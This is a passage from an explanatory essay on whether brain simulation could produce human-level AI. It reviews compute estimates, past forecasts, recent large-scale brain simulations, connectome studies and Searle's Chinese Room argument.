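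Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found that their answers often depended on where they put the burden of proof. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with all the biology and want evidence before leaving anything out. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this by experiment, partly because they don't know what most brain circuits are for and so can't check whether a simplified version still works.

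### Matching a brain and simulating one

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to do the tasks a brain does. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Simulating the brain's cells and molecules in detail, which these estimates don't cover, could require vastly more.

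For example, adding two numbers on a pocket calculator takes one operation, but simulating all the electrons that move through the calculator during the addition would take an enormous number.

A working brain model would show how much computing power is enough, but not how much is necessary. Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might use far fewer.

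Some estimates start from a task that computers can already do, rather than from the brain's mechanisms. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process images, with 10^9 calculations per second. He then scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. In 2005 Kurzweil scaled up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation used 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10^15 for 100 billion neurons.

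Both calculations assume that the rest of the brain is about as easy to replace as the part they started from. Carlsmith gives them less weight for this reason, and because it isn't clear that the programs do everything the original tissue does. Some newer neural networks predict the behaviour of individual neurons closely, but they use between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. At the top of that range, simulating one cell takes ten times as much computing power as Moravec estimated for the entire retina. This doesn't prove Moravec's figure was too low, since researchers built these networks for accuracy rather than efficiency.

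The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by one calculation that Carlsmith cites, it can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 of these irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than this, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The limit doesn't apply to simulating the brain's molecules, which would take more than 10^20 times as much computing power.

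The difference between simulating a brain and matching it matters because premise 3 of the brain-simulation argument is about a model of the brain, while the argument's conclusion is only about AGI. Moravec's 10^14 is a figure for matching the brain, so it doesn't show that computers can already simulate one. It is also a mistake to use the 10^25 in the metabolome row as evidence that AGI is far away, because that figure is for simulation.

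### A lower bound of 10^21?

Dettmers, who doubts that brain simulations are good evidence about AI, estimated in 2015 that the brain needs about 10^21 FLOP/s. He considered this a lower bound, because it left out the chemistry inside neurons, and he concluded that runaway progress in AI was unlikely this century. His calculation was:

(8.6 × 10^10) neurons × 200 time steps per second × 10,000 synapses × 250 dendritic branches × 25 combinations of recent time steps ≈ 1.1 × 10^21

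This estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the number of branches when it should add them, because each synapse sits on only one of the neuron's 250 branches. A program could update the 10,000 synapses, add up their effects on each branch and then combine the 250 totals, which takes about 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million. It could also store the effects of recent activity in a few running totals instead of going back over 25 combinations of past steps. Most synapses are idle at most steps, so skipping them saves roughly another factor of ten. Together these changes lower the estimate by a factor of about 50,000, to roughly 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

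The corrected number isn't a reliable estimate either, because Dettmers may be right that the missing chemistry matters. But his calculation can't establish a lower bound on the computing power AGI needs, because counting the events in a neuron doesn't rule out a method that does the same work with less computation.

### Memory and communication

FLOP/s measure arithmetic, and a brain simulation does very little arithmetic with each number it stores. When a spike arrives, the computer has to find the strength of the right synapse in memory, move it to a processor and perhaps do one addition. The processor may therefore spend most of its time waiting for data. In a brain, the synapse both stores its strength and uses it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from elsewhere.

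Storing the network is difficult in itself. Furber allowed one byte for each of 10^15 synapses, or 1,000 terabytes, which would have cost about $100 million at 2004 prices. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per connection for a spiking network, to record each connection's target and state, which brings the total to 8,000 terabytes. El Capitan could nearly do the arithmetic for a human-sized spiking network in real time, but it has only a little over 5,000 terabytes of memory, so it couldn't hold the whole network at once.

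In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, ran a model of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. Storing the synapses' strengths would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so his program recalculated the connections each time it needed them. This method works only if a formula can generate the connections, so it isn't suitable for copying a real brain, whose connections come from its own growth and experience.

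The capacity of memory chips has also grown much faster than their speed. Sandberg and Bostrom found that a dollar bought ten times as much memory every 4.8 years, but that access took 18.9 years to become ten times faster. If both trends continue, each new generation of computers will take longer to read through its whole memory.

A simulation that runs on thousands of processors must also send spikes between them. A weather model mostly exchanges data between neighbouring cells, but a neuron can connect to thousands of others, some on the far side of the brain. In Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?*, Luis Bettencourt, a Los Alamos scientist who was working on a simulation of the visual cortex, gives this as a reason supercomputers struggle to simulate brains. Supercomputers work best when each processor can handle its own piece of a problem, and densely connected networks don't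 divide neatly.

Furber thought the traffic was manageable. He imagined 100,000 computers, each simulating a million neurons that fire ten times per second. Each computer would send about one gigabit per second, which was already practical in 2004. But the whole machine would carry 100,000 times as much, so its designers would have to place strongly connected neurons close together. Brains evolved under a similar pressure, since long axons take up space and use energy.

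### A million lines of code

In 2010 Kurzweil estimated how much software a brain simulation needs. The human genome has three billion pairs of letters, which take up about 800 million bytes. He reckoned that removing repetition would shrink this to 50 million bytes and that about half of it describes the brain. That half, 25 million bytes, is equivalent to about a million lines of code. Sejnowski reportedly agreed that this might be enough to simulate the brain.

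The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and for controlling when cells make them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to each other and their surroundings. Myers gave the example of RHEB, a small brain protein that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's program. Biologists couldn't work out what RHEB does from its sequence and had to do experiments, which showed that its effects depend on several other proteins.

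Kurzweil replied that he had been measuring how complicated the brain's design is, not proposing to build a brain from its genome. He also said he had expected scientists to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not within one decade as Myers had reported.

Kurzweil's 25 million bytes may be a reasonable measure of the brain's design, but it tells us very little about the size of a finished brain model. Furber's one byte per synapse is 40 million times as much, and much of the difference comes from growth and learning. Starting from the short program would mean simulating the growth of a brain, with its proteins and genes. That is one of the rows in the table that need a lot of computing power, so the program can take a very long time to run even though it is short.

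Myers overstates his case when he says that nobody can simulate a brain without knowing exactly how every protein works. That may be true of a simulation that grows a brain from its genome, but one that copies an adult brain could do without most of this knowledge if simple rules for neurons and synapses were accurate enough. Whether they are again depends on the level of detail a simulation needs.

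### Forecasts from hardware

Several people have predicted a date for human-level AI or a simulated brain by estimating how much computing the brain needs and extending a trend in computer speed. Enough of those dates have passed to check how well the method works.

Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. By his measure they did, since a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP/s by 2020, according to Carlsmith. Moravec also thought that computing power was the main limit on AI, and AI's rapid progress since then gives that view some support. But engineers made that progress by training neural networks on large amounts of data, not by simulating brains, and experts still dispute whether any AI system is as intelligent as a person.

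Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's power around 2020 and AI to reach human level around 2030. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 20 times his 1999 estimate for the brain. So his hardware forecast was met, and his date for human-level AI is still a few years away. Myers understood him to promise a reverse-engineered brain by 2020, and if he did, that forecast failed.

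In a 2009 talk in Oxford, Markram repeated his ten-year forecast, which moved the date for a detailed simulation of a human brain to 2019. He was counting on computers that could perform about 10^18 operations per second. In 2022, Frontier in Tennessee became the first publicly ranked machine to reach that speed, but no working model of a human brain followed. In 2018, Markram estimated that a molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, or 400 billion times the speed he had counted on in 2009.

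Modha's group at IBM also estimated in 2009 that a real-time simulation of the human brain would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s, and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2019. They reached it in 2022. The forecast covered only how fast a model with simplified neurons would run, not its abilities.

Izhikevich was more careful. His 2005 run took 50 days to simulate one second, and he calculated that a real-time version would need about a million processors running at 384 gigahertz, each more than a hundred times as fast as his own. He expected this no earlier than 2016. Nobody had such a machine in 2016, so his forecast was right, but it was easy to get right because it gave only the earliest possible date.

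Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast gives the clearest test of the hardware trend. They started from Roadrunner's 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and assumed that supercomputers would become ten times faster every 3.7 years. On that trend, a 2025 machine would have reached about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than 20 times El Capitan's speed. The actual improvement was closer to tenfold every five years. Supercomputers would reach the 10^22 FLOP/s of the electrophysiology row in about 2033 on the original trend. If the slower pace continues for another twenty years, they will reach it in the mid-2040s.

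## What brain simulations have reproduced so far

Supercomputers can now run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Such a network simulates a brain only if its connections and activity also match those of a real brain. Premise 3 of the brain-simulation argument requires this match as well as the size, because nobody expects 86 billion randomly connected neurons to think.

Researchers can compare a simulation's output with another program's to check whether the computer solved the equations correctly, or with recordings from an animal or a person to check whether the equations describe a brain. Papers reporting the largest simulations contain a great deal about speed and memory, but much less about how the networks compare with recordings.

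### Early runs

Izhikevich's 2005 network, which took 50 days to simulate one second, produced rhythms like those in recordings of brain waves. He ran it to learn what computing resources a model of that size would need, and wrote that one simulated second could add nothing significant to neuroscience.

In 2009, Modha's group at IBM announced a "cat brain" with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses. Markram called it a hoax, complaining that IBM's neurons were single points with no branches or detailed ion channels. In his view, the network had little in common with a cat's brain except its number of parts.

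Markram's own Blue Brain project used its computing power to model finer detail instead. In 2015 his team published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The neurons had realistic branches, but the team had measured only a small share of the connections and filled in the rest using statistical rules. The model reproduced several laboratory findings that the team hadn't tuned it to match, including a switch between synchronised and irregular activity. These findings are about tissue, though, and a rat doesn't do anything with so small a piece of cortex alone, so the model had no ability that the team could test.

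In 2013, researchers using Japan's K computer again focused on the size of the simulation. They connected the nerve cells at random, according to Dice (2013). RIKEN (2013), the Japanese research institute that announced the result, called it encouraging for the Human Brain Project, which was due to start that October. Markus Diesmann, who led the team, predicted that exascale computers would make it possible to simulate the whole brain neuron by neuron.

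### A mouse cortex and a network for JUPITER

Exascale computers now exist, and Diesmann was roughly right about what they can run. The table compares the main recent simulations, including one that its designers have projected but not run.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Source of the wiring | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, Japan | Atlases of mouse cell types and of connections between regions | Speed, activity at rest |
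| Random network | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Leonardo, Italy | Random | Speed, memory use |
| Projected random network | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER, Germany | Random | Feasibility, extrapolated from smaller tests |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | One person's brain scans, random in detail | Speed, match with the same person's scans |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, China | Brain scans, random in detail | Speed, a sample of spikes at rest |

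The mouse cortex simulation has the fewest neurons and by far the most detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, told GeekWire (2025) that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. The model's wiring is based partly on an atlas that gives the relative strength of projections between regions of the mouse brain, but not which neurons connect to which.

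The Allen Institute describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state. The model has no plasticity, so its synapses don't change with experience. It also lacks neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons behave) and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov told GeekWire that filling these gaps would require much more data than anyone has, and that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

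*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper from Diesmann's team, reports running a network of 230.4 million neurons on 1,024 processors of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. To estimate how much memory and setup time larger networks would need, the team had four processors each build their own share of a network as if thousands of others were building the rest, but they did not simulate any spikes in it. News reports gave the impression, which the paper does not support, that the JUPITER network had already run. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* said the team had demonstrated that a network matching the human cortex's 20 billion neurons could run on the machine.

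They concluded from these tests that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would fit on JUPITER. That network would have fewer than a third of the human cortex's roughly 350 trillion synapses.

Golosio and colleagues also ran an existing model of 32 visual areas in a macaque monkey's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. They checked that its spikes had the same statistics as those from an earlier version of their software. This shows that the new software works, but it can't show that the model accurately represents a macaque's cortex.

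### The Digital Brain

The two human-sized networks use one of the simplest models of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron is a single point with a voltage V, which changes according to

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

Here, I is the current arriving from synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, V_rest is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly any extra voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. The model has no dendrites, and it reduces the ion channels to a single rule.

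The Digital Brain is the only simulation in the table whose builders report a detailed comparison with a human brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, based it on scans of a co-author's brain. They divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks, called voxels, and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They took the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another from diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres but can't show which way signals travel along them.

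The model's 47.8 trillion synapses are between a twentieth and a half of the brain's total, depending on the estimate. The average numbers of connections that Lu and colleagues give for each region add up to only half the model's total, perhaps because the total counts each connection twice, once for each of the two kinds of receptor it acts through.

The team tuned the strengths of the model's synapses until it reproduced the author's functional MRI signal, an indirect measure of neural activity based on blood oxygen. With the author at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the team kept adjusting the model to follow this same recording, so the correlation measures how closely they could fit the model to a known signal rather than how well it predicts a new one.

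In a second, harder test, the author looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant they were. The team worked out from his scans what currents would make the model's primary visual area behave as his had, injected those currents and let the activity spread. The model did not receive the pictures themselves. The correlation between the model's activity and his was above 0.98 in the visual area, where the team had forced the match, and averaged 0.53 over the whole brain. It fell to 0.35 in the brainstem.

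The team also fitted a formula that linked the author's real brain activity to his ratings, and then applied it to the model's activity. The predictions correlated with his ratings at 0.575, so they explained about a third of the variation. The network therefore preserved information about the pictures, but that information came from a brain that had already looked at them, and the model didn't see or judge them itself.

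The MRI comparison also provides little evidence about the value of size. Lu and colleagues tuned a version with 200 million neurons and found that much larger networks with the same settings gave highly consistent signals. Tuning the smaller version saves computing time, but the consistency means that the test can barely distinguish 86 billion neurons from a network 430 times smaller.

In the commentary *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) of Sandia National Laboratories credit the Digital Brain as the first simulation of its scale to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task. They add that its experiments can only paint the brain "in broad strokes". Lu and colleagues, who built the model, say that fitting the MRI signal is limited evidence of the model's scientific value.

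### CerebroSim, part by part

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. This matches the number of neurons in a human brain and the lower estimates of its number of synapses. Judged by size alone, CerebroSim is the best candidate yet for a simulated human brain.

CerebroSim is an impressive piece of engineering. It moves spikes between processors faster by bundling messages that are going the same way. Because a real spike takes time to travel along an axon, it can also send data for later steps while the processors are still working on the current one. In tests, these techniques made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as standard methods did. The largest run used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, though the whole network fitted on 4,608. That run sustained 24 petaflops, about 1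 per cent of those nodes' peak speed, so arithmetic was far from being the bottleneck.

The wiring is much less impressive. CerebroSim divides the brain into 19,968 voxels with an average of 4.3 million neurons each. If diffusion imaging suggests that a tenth of the connections leaving one voxel end in another, the program sends about a tenth of the first voxel's outgoing connections there and picks the individual neurons at random. It also draws each connection's strength and delay at random from a bell curve.

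There are about 400 million ordered pairs of voxels, so the scans provide at most 400 million numbers about which voxels connect. That is one number for every 250,000 synapses, and a random number generator determines the rest of the wiring.

If memories are stored in the strengths of particular synapses, the scans don't capture them. Two people who speak different languages may have very similar brains at the scale of a voxel.

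Random wiring alone wouldn't rule out intelligence, since artificial neural networks also start with random connection strengths and become useful when training changes them. But CerebroSim starts without knowledge and can't acquire any, because its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out synaptic plasticity because, they say, biologists don't know enough about it to set its parameters across a whole brain.

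CerebroSim saves memory partly by regenerating connections whenever a neuron fires, as Izhikevich's program did. This works only because the synapses never change. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain, this technique and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original.

The input is random too. Each neuron receives background spikes from its own random process, which stands in for everything the model leaves out. The simulated brain receives no sensory input and has no task to perform.

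To show what the network does, Feng and colleagues plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons, or about one neuron in 15 million, for a healthy brain and for one with epilepsy. The neurons come from four voxels of the area that handles touch. In the healthy version they fire steadily and irregularly. In the epileptic version they fire in clusters, and inhibitory neurons seem to follow the excitatory ones less closely. The paper describes these differences in words and doesn't compare either plot numerically with recordings from patients. Steady, irregular firing is also weak evidence that a model is right, because theorists have known for decades that random networks of a few thousand simple neurons can produce it when excitation and inhibition balance.

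Feng and colleagues acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI signals. They hope that better models of how neural activity affects blood flow will remove it. That could happen, but the mismatch could also mean that the simulated activity is wrong.

Before CerebroSim appeared, Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, spoke to New Scientist about the JUPITER plan. He said that researchers might make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain" (quoted in Tangermann). Diesmann was more hopeful and told the magazine that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. He may be right, but none of the runs in the table tested for an ability that appears only at full size.

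CerebroSim supports one part of the brain-simulation argument, that computers can now run a spiking network the size of a human brain. However, its builders did not know what to put in the network.

### Smaller models that perform tasks

Some much smaller models have reproduced some abilities. In 2012 Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada published Spaun, a network of 2.5 million spiking neurons that could recognise handwritten digits, remember lists and complete simple number patterns. The group worked out mathematically what each part of the network should compute, then solved for connection strengths that would make the neurons compute it. Spaun's abilities therefore came largely from a theory of how the brain might do these tasks rather than from measurements of the brain's wiring.

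Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a more recent model built by researchers at Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University. They assembled it from circuits of a few neurons each, connected the circuits according to known biology, and included the effects of neuromodulators such as acetylcholine. The model learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories about as well as laboratory animals had, with similarly erratic progress, although the researchers hadn't trained it on data from the animals. It also led them to notice a group of neurons in the animal data that behaved unexpectedly.

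This is better evidence for premise 4 than anything CerebroSim has produced, because the model did something the animals do. The evidence is narrow, because sorting dots is a simple task and the designers chose circuits they already thought could perform such functions. Still, a small model with plausible circuits and a way to learn reproduced an ability that randomly wired models have not.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

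Simulating an animal's brain takes more than knowing its connectome. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, few enough for any laptop to simulate, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

The map has led to some correct predictions. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) used it to work out which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. They removed each type of neuron from the map in turn and calculated whether signals from the touch sensors could still control as many muscles independently as before. The calculation identified several types that biologists already knew were important for movement, and one, PDB, whose function nobody knew. When the researchers destroyed PDB in living worms, the worms favored one side of the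 body much less than usual when making deep turns.

Predicting how strongly each neuron responds is harder than calculating which muscles a signal can reach. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these responses in the worm's head by switching on one neuron at a time with light and watching how others reacted, for more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from those predicted by a model based on the wiring. Some neurons affected others without any direct connection.

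Part of the explanation is that neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. A wiring diagram doesn't show these signals. Randi and colleagues found that some of them produced responses in less than a second. Mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides normally had fewer of these responses. The team's map of measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical map did.

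### Predictions from the fly's wiring

Simulations of the fruit fly brain have produced better results. The brain has about 140,000 neurons, and the connectome published in 2024 lists 54.5 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a simulation with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others.

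Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons spread activity to neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger feeding movements, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. It did similarly well with the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. These results show that wiring can predict a lot about how these circuits behave, even in a model that leaves out much else.

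But the model succeeded on feeding and grooming, where signals travel fairly directly from the senses to the muscles, so predicting the behavior is mostly a matter of tracing which neurons the signals reach. The model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, while a living fly's brain is always active. Its synapses don't change and it has no neuropeptides, so it can't show how a fly learns to avoid a smell or why a hungry fly behaves differently from a full one.

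Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) studied the fly's visual system, where the properties of individual neurons matter more. They built a network from the measured connections among 64 types of neuron, then used machine learning to find values for the neurons' unknown properties that let the network detect motion. The training used no recordings of neural activity, but the trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including the responses of cells that respond most strongly to movement in one direction.

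To get this result, the researchers needed to know both the circuit's wiring and its task, which was detecting motion. For most of the human brain, nobody can state the task precisely enough to train a network on it.

The unknown properties matter because they can determine whether a signal dies out or grows, even when the wiring is identical. In a simple model of a neuron that excites itself, its activity at each step is its previous activity multiplied by its responsiveness. If the activity starts at 1, after twenty steps it falls to about 0.12 with a responsiveness of 0.9, but rises to about 6.7 with a responsiveness of 1.1.

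Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, examined this problem in large networks with many loops. They gave a "student" network the connections of an artificial "teacher" network, but not its neuron properties, and trained the student to do the same task. The student often learned the task while its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's, so a perfect connectome was not enough to determine the activity. When the researchers also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it began to correctly predict the activity of the others.

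This result explains how researchers could know the worm's wiring for decades without producing a working simulation of it. It also suggests that people who want to copy brains may not need to record every neuron. However, the networks were artificial, and the student network used the right kind of equations from the start, which nobody can guarantee for a model of a real brain.

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) moved the fly's connectome onto Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed to handle spikes efficiently, but faster hardware doesn't reveal the neurons' unknown properties.

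### What remains to be measured, and what it would cost

A convincing simulation of a mammal's brain would need a connectome, the strength of each synapse, the ion channels in each type of neuron, the places where neuropeptides and neuromodulators act, and the rules by which synapses change. Electron microscope images show the size of a synapse, which is a rough guide to its strength, but very little about how it will change. Wang and Aimone point out that learning and the rewiring of synapses happen over seconds to months, while most large simulations cover seconds.

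Researchers also need recordings of brain activity to test the finished model, preferably from the same brain that supplied the wiring. Feng and colleagues note that no existing method captures individual spikes, connections and whole-brain activity together. The MICrONS project came closest in a mammal. In 2025 it published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and recordings of about 75,000 neurons made while the mouse watched films. A whole mouse brain has several hundred times that volume.

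The cost of mapping a mouse brain seems to be falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging the brain's 70 million neurons would cost $200 million to $300 million. Software that traces neurons through the images makes mistakes, and paying people to correct them would add $7 billion to $21 billion. The work could take up to 17 years. Asimov Press now projects that mapping the brain would take five years and cost about $100 million, at least 70 times less than the earlier estimate.

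Three techniques account for most of the difference. A swelling polymer can enlarge brain tissue twenty times, letting researchers trace neurons with light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Protein "barcodes" from the non-profit E11 Bio give neurons distinct colours, making them easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, does much of the proofreading, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would still take more than seven million hours, so a project would have to proofread many parts at once.

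The $100 million figure for mapping a mouse brain is a projection by a writer enthusiastic about brain emulation, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume, so at the same cost per cubic millimetre, its connectome would cost about $300 billion. That excludes the cost of measuring the properties that a connectome leaves out.

### Training a model on recorded activity

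Researchers at Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, which is unrelated to the Digital Brain described above, plan to record people's brain activity and train a model to predict it, without modeling the brain's wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they will collect the data over five years and that questions remain about whether the model is feasible and how useful it would be.

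Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten rounds of recording, each covering a different kind of mental activity. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The team scans them with a 7-tesla MRI machine to locate brain activity, and separately with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields to time it, but neither method can distinguish individual neurons.

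Earlier work suggests that such models can predict well. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that researchers recorded more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films such as *Mad Max*. A model trained on these recordings predicted how the mice's neurons would respond to new videos and to still images, which the films hadn't contained. The researchers could adapt the model to an individual mouse with a little extra training. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a similar model for people, which the company says can predict the brain's response to almost any sight or sound.

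Each of these groups calls its model a digital twin, but the model may work nothing like a brain internally. It learns to predict brain activity from what the subject sees, using any calculations that give the right answer. Landgrebe and Smith's warning about systems that learn from samples applies here, because a model trained on brain recordings of people watching films may fail when someone does something unlike anything in those recordings. The mouse model's success with still images is some evidence against this worry, though still images are not very different from films.

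A model that predicted brain activity accurately enough in every situation would also predict the signals the brain sends to the muscles, including those used in speech. It would therefore reproduce what the person can do, even though it copied none of the brain's mechanisms. The Stanford project is far from producing such a model. Its recordings average over many thousands of neurons, and its stated purpose is to help researchers understand the brain and treat its disorders.

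## Whether simulated thinking is thinking

No existing simulation is close enough to a human brain to test premise 4, so philosophers argue about an imaginary one. According to premise 4, if a supercomputer ran a model of a particular woman's brain that was accurate at whatever level of detail matters, the model would think as she does. John Searle, the best-known critic of this idea, would accept that someone might build such a model but deny that it had any thoughts.

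### The storm and the Chinese Room

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that there is no reason to suppose a simulation of understanding understands anything, since a simulated storm gets nobody wet and a simulated fire won't burn down the neighbourhood. Likewise, nobody expects to get milk by simulating lactation, or sugar by simulating photosynthesis. His later essay *Can Computers Think?* adds the flow of money through the British economy and the balance of power in the Labour Party, which a program can model without any real money being spent or votes being won.

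In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says that computers can simulate a brain in the same sense that they can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or air traffic over Latin America. He therefore grants premise 3, at least in principle. Like the argument's proponents, he compares simulating a brain to simulating the weather, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

Searle holds that a thinking thing needs the causal powers by which brains produce minds, whatever its chemistry, and that running a program doesn't by itself provide them. He doesn't think that only neurons can think. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied ever holding that a computer couldn't be conscious because it consists of transistors. If Martians had minds and nothing but green slime in their heads, he would accept that the slime could do what neurons do.

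Searle's explanation of why a program would lack these powers comes from his Chinese Room thought experiment, not from the storm example. He was responding to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying each symbol only by its shape. People outside treat the incoming symbols as questions and the outgoing ones as answers. The answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle doesn't understand a word of them. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

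Stripped of the story, the argument has three premises:

1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form (syntax).
2. Thoughts have content, meaning that they are about something (semantics).
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.

If all three premises are true, no program is enough by itself to produce a mind. Faster computers can't change this, since the argument doesn't depend on speed.

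One reply that Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT closely resembles the brain-simulation argument. In this reply, the program copies the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle first remarks that this is an odd proposal from an AI researcher, because the field had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the rule book with a system of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and the man looks up which valves to open and close until the right answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, such a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out their power to produce thoughts.

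This example relies on intuition about a system nobody can picture. By Carlsmith's lowest estimate, spikes reach the brain's synapses about 10^13 times per second. A man who turned one valve per second would need more than 300,000 years to simulate one second of reading. Ray Kurzweil made a similar objection to the original room in a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books and added that none of his own neurons understand English either. Searle answered that he had never supposed a man could carry out all the steps, and that billions of meaningless steps are no more meaningful than a few. That may be true, but a reader who knew only what a single neuron does might be just as sure that 86 billion of them couldn't understand anything.

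### What the storm comparison assumes

As an analogy, the storm argument looks like this:

1. A simulated storm isn't wet.
2. Thinking is like wetness in this respect.
3. So simulated thinking isn't thinking.

Nobody disputes the first premise, but the second often goes unstated. An opponent can make an argument of the same form from a different example: a simulated sum is a sum, thinking is like adding, and so simulated thinking is thinking. This example is also hard to dispute, so the conclusion depends on whether thinking is like adding.

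Colin Hales, the engineer and neuroscientist who wrote The Conversation's article, supports the comparison by claiming that science has no precedent for a computed model being the thing it models. He thinks AGI needs the brain's physics, including the electromagnetic fields through which he says neurons influence one another. He proposes building inorganic brain tissue that has these fields and experimenting to find out what it can do, much as the Wright brothers flew before anyone had worked out the detailed physics of flight.

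Hales's examples, fire and flight, suit his conclusion because both processes move matter and energy around. Other natural processes calculate something. A desert ant searching for food keeps a running total of the directions and distances it has walked, so it can head straight home. A program that does the same calculation with the same directions and distances gets the actual way home, and a robot that followed it would arrive at the nest. So a computed model can do what a natural process does, at least when the process is itself a kind of calculation. Hales would have to show that human thought is more like burning than like the ant's calculation.

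### Sums, chess and oil refineries

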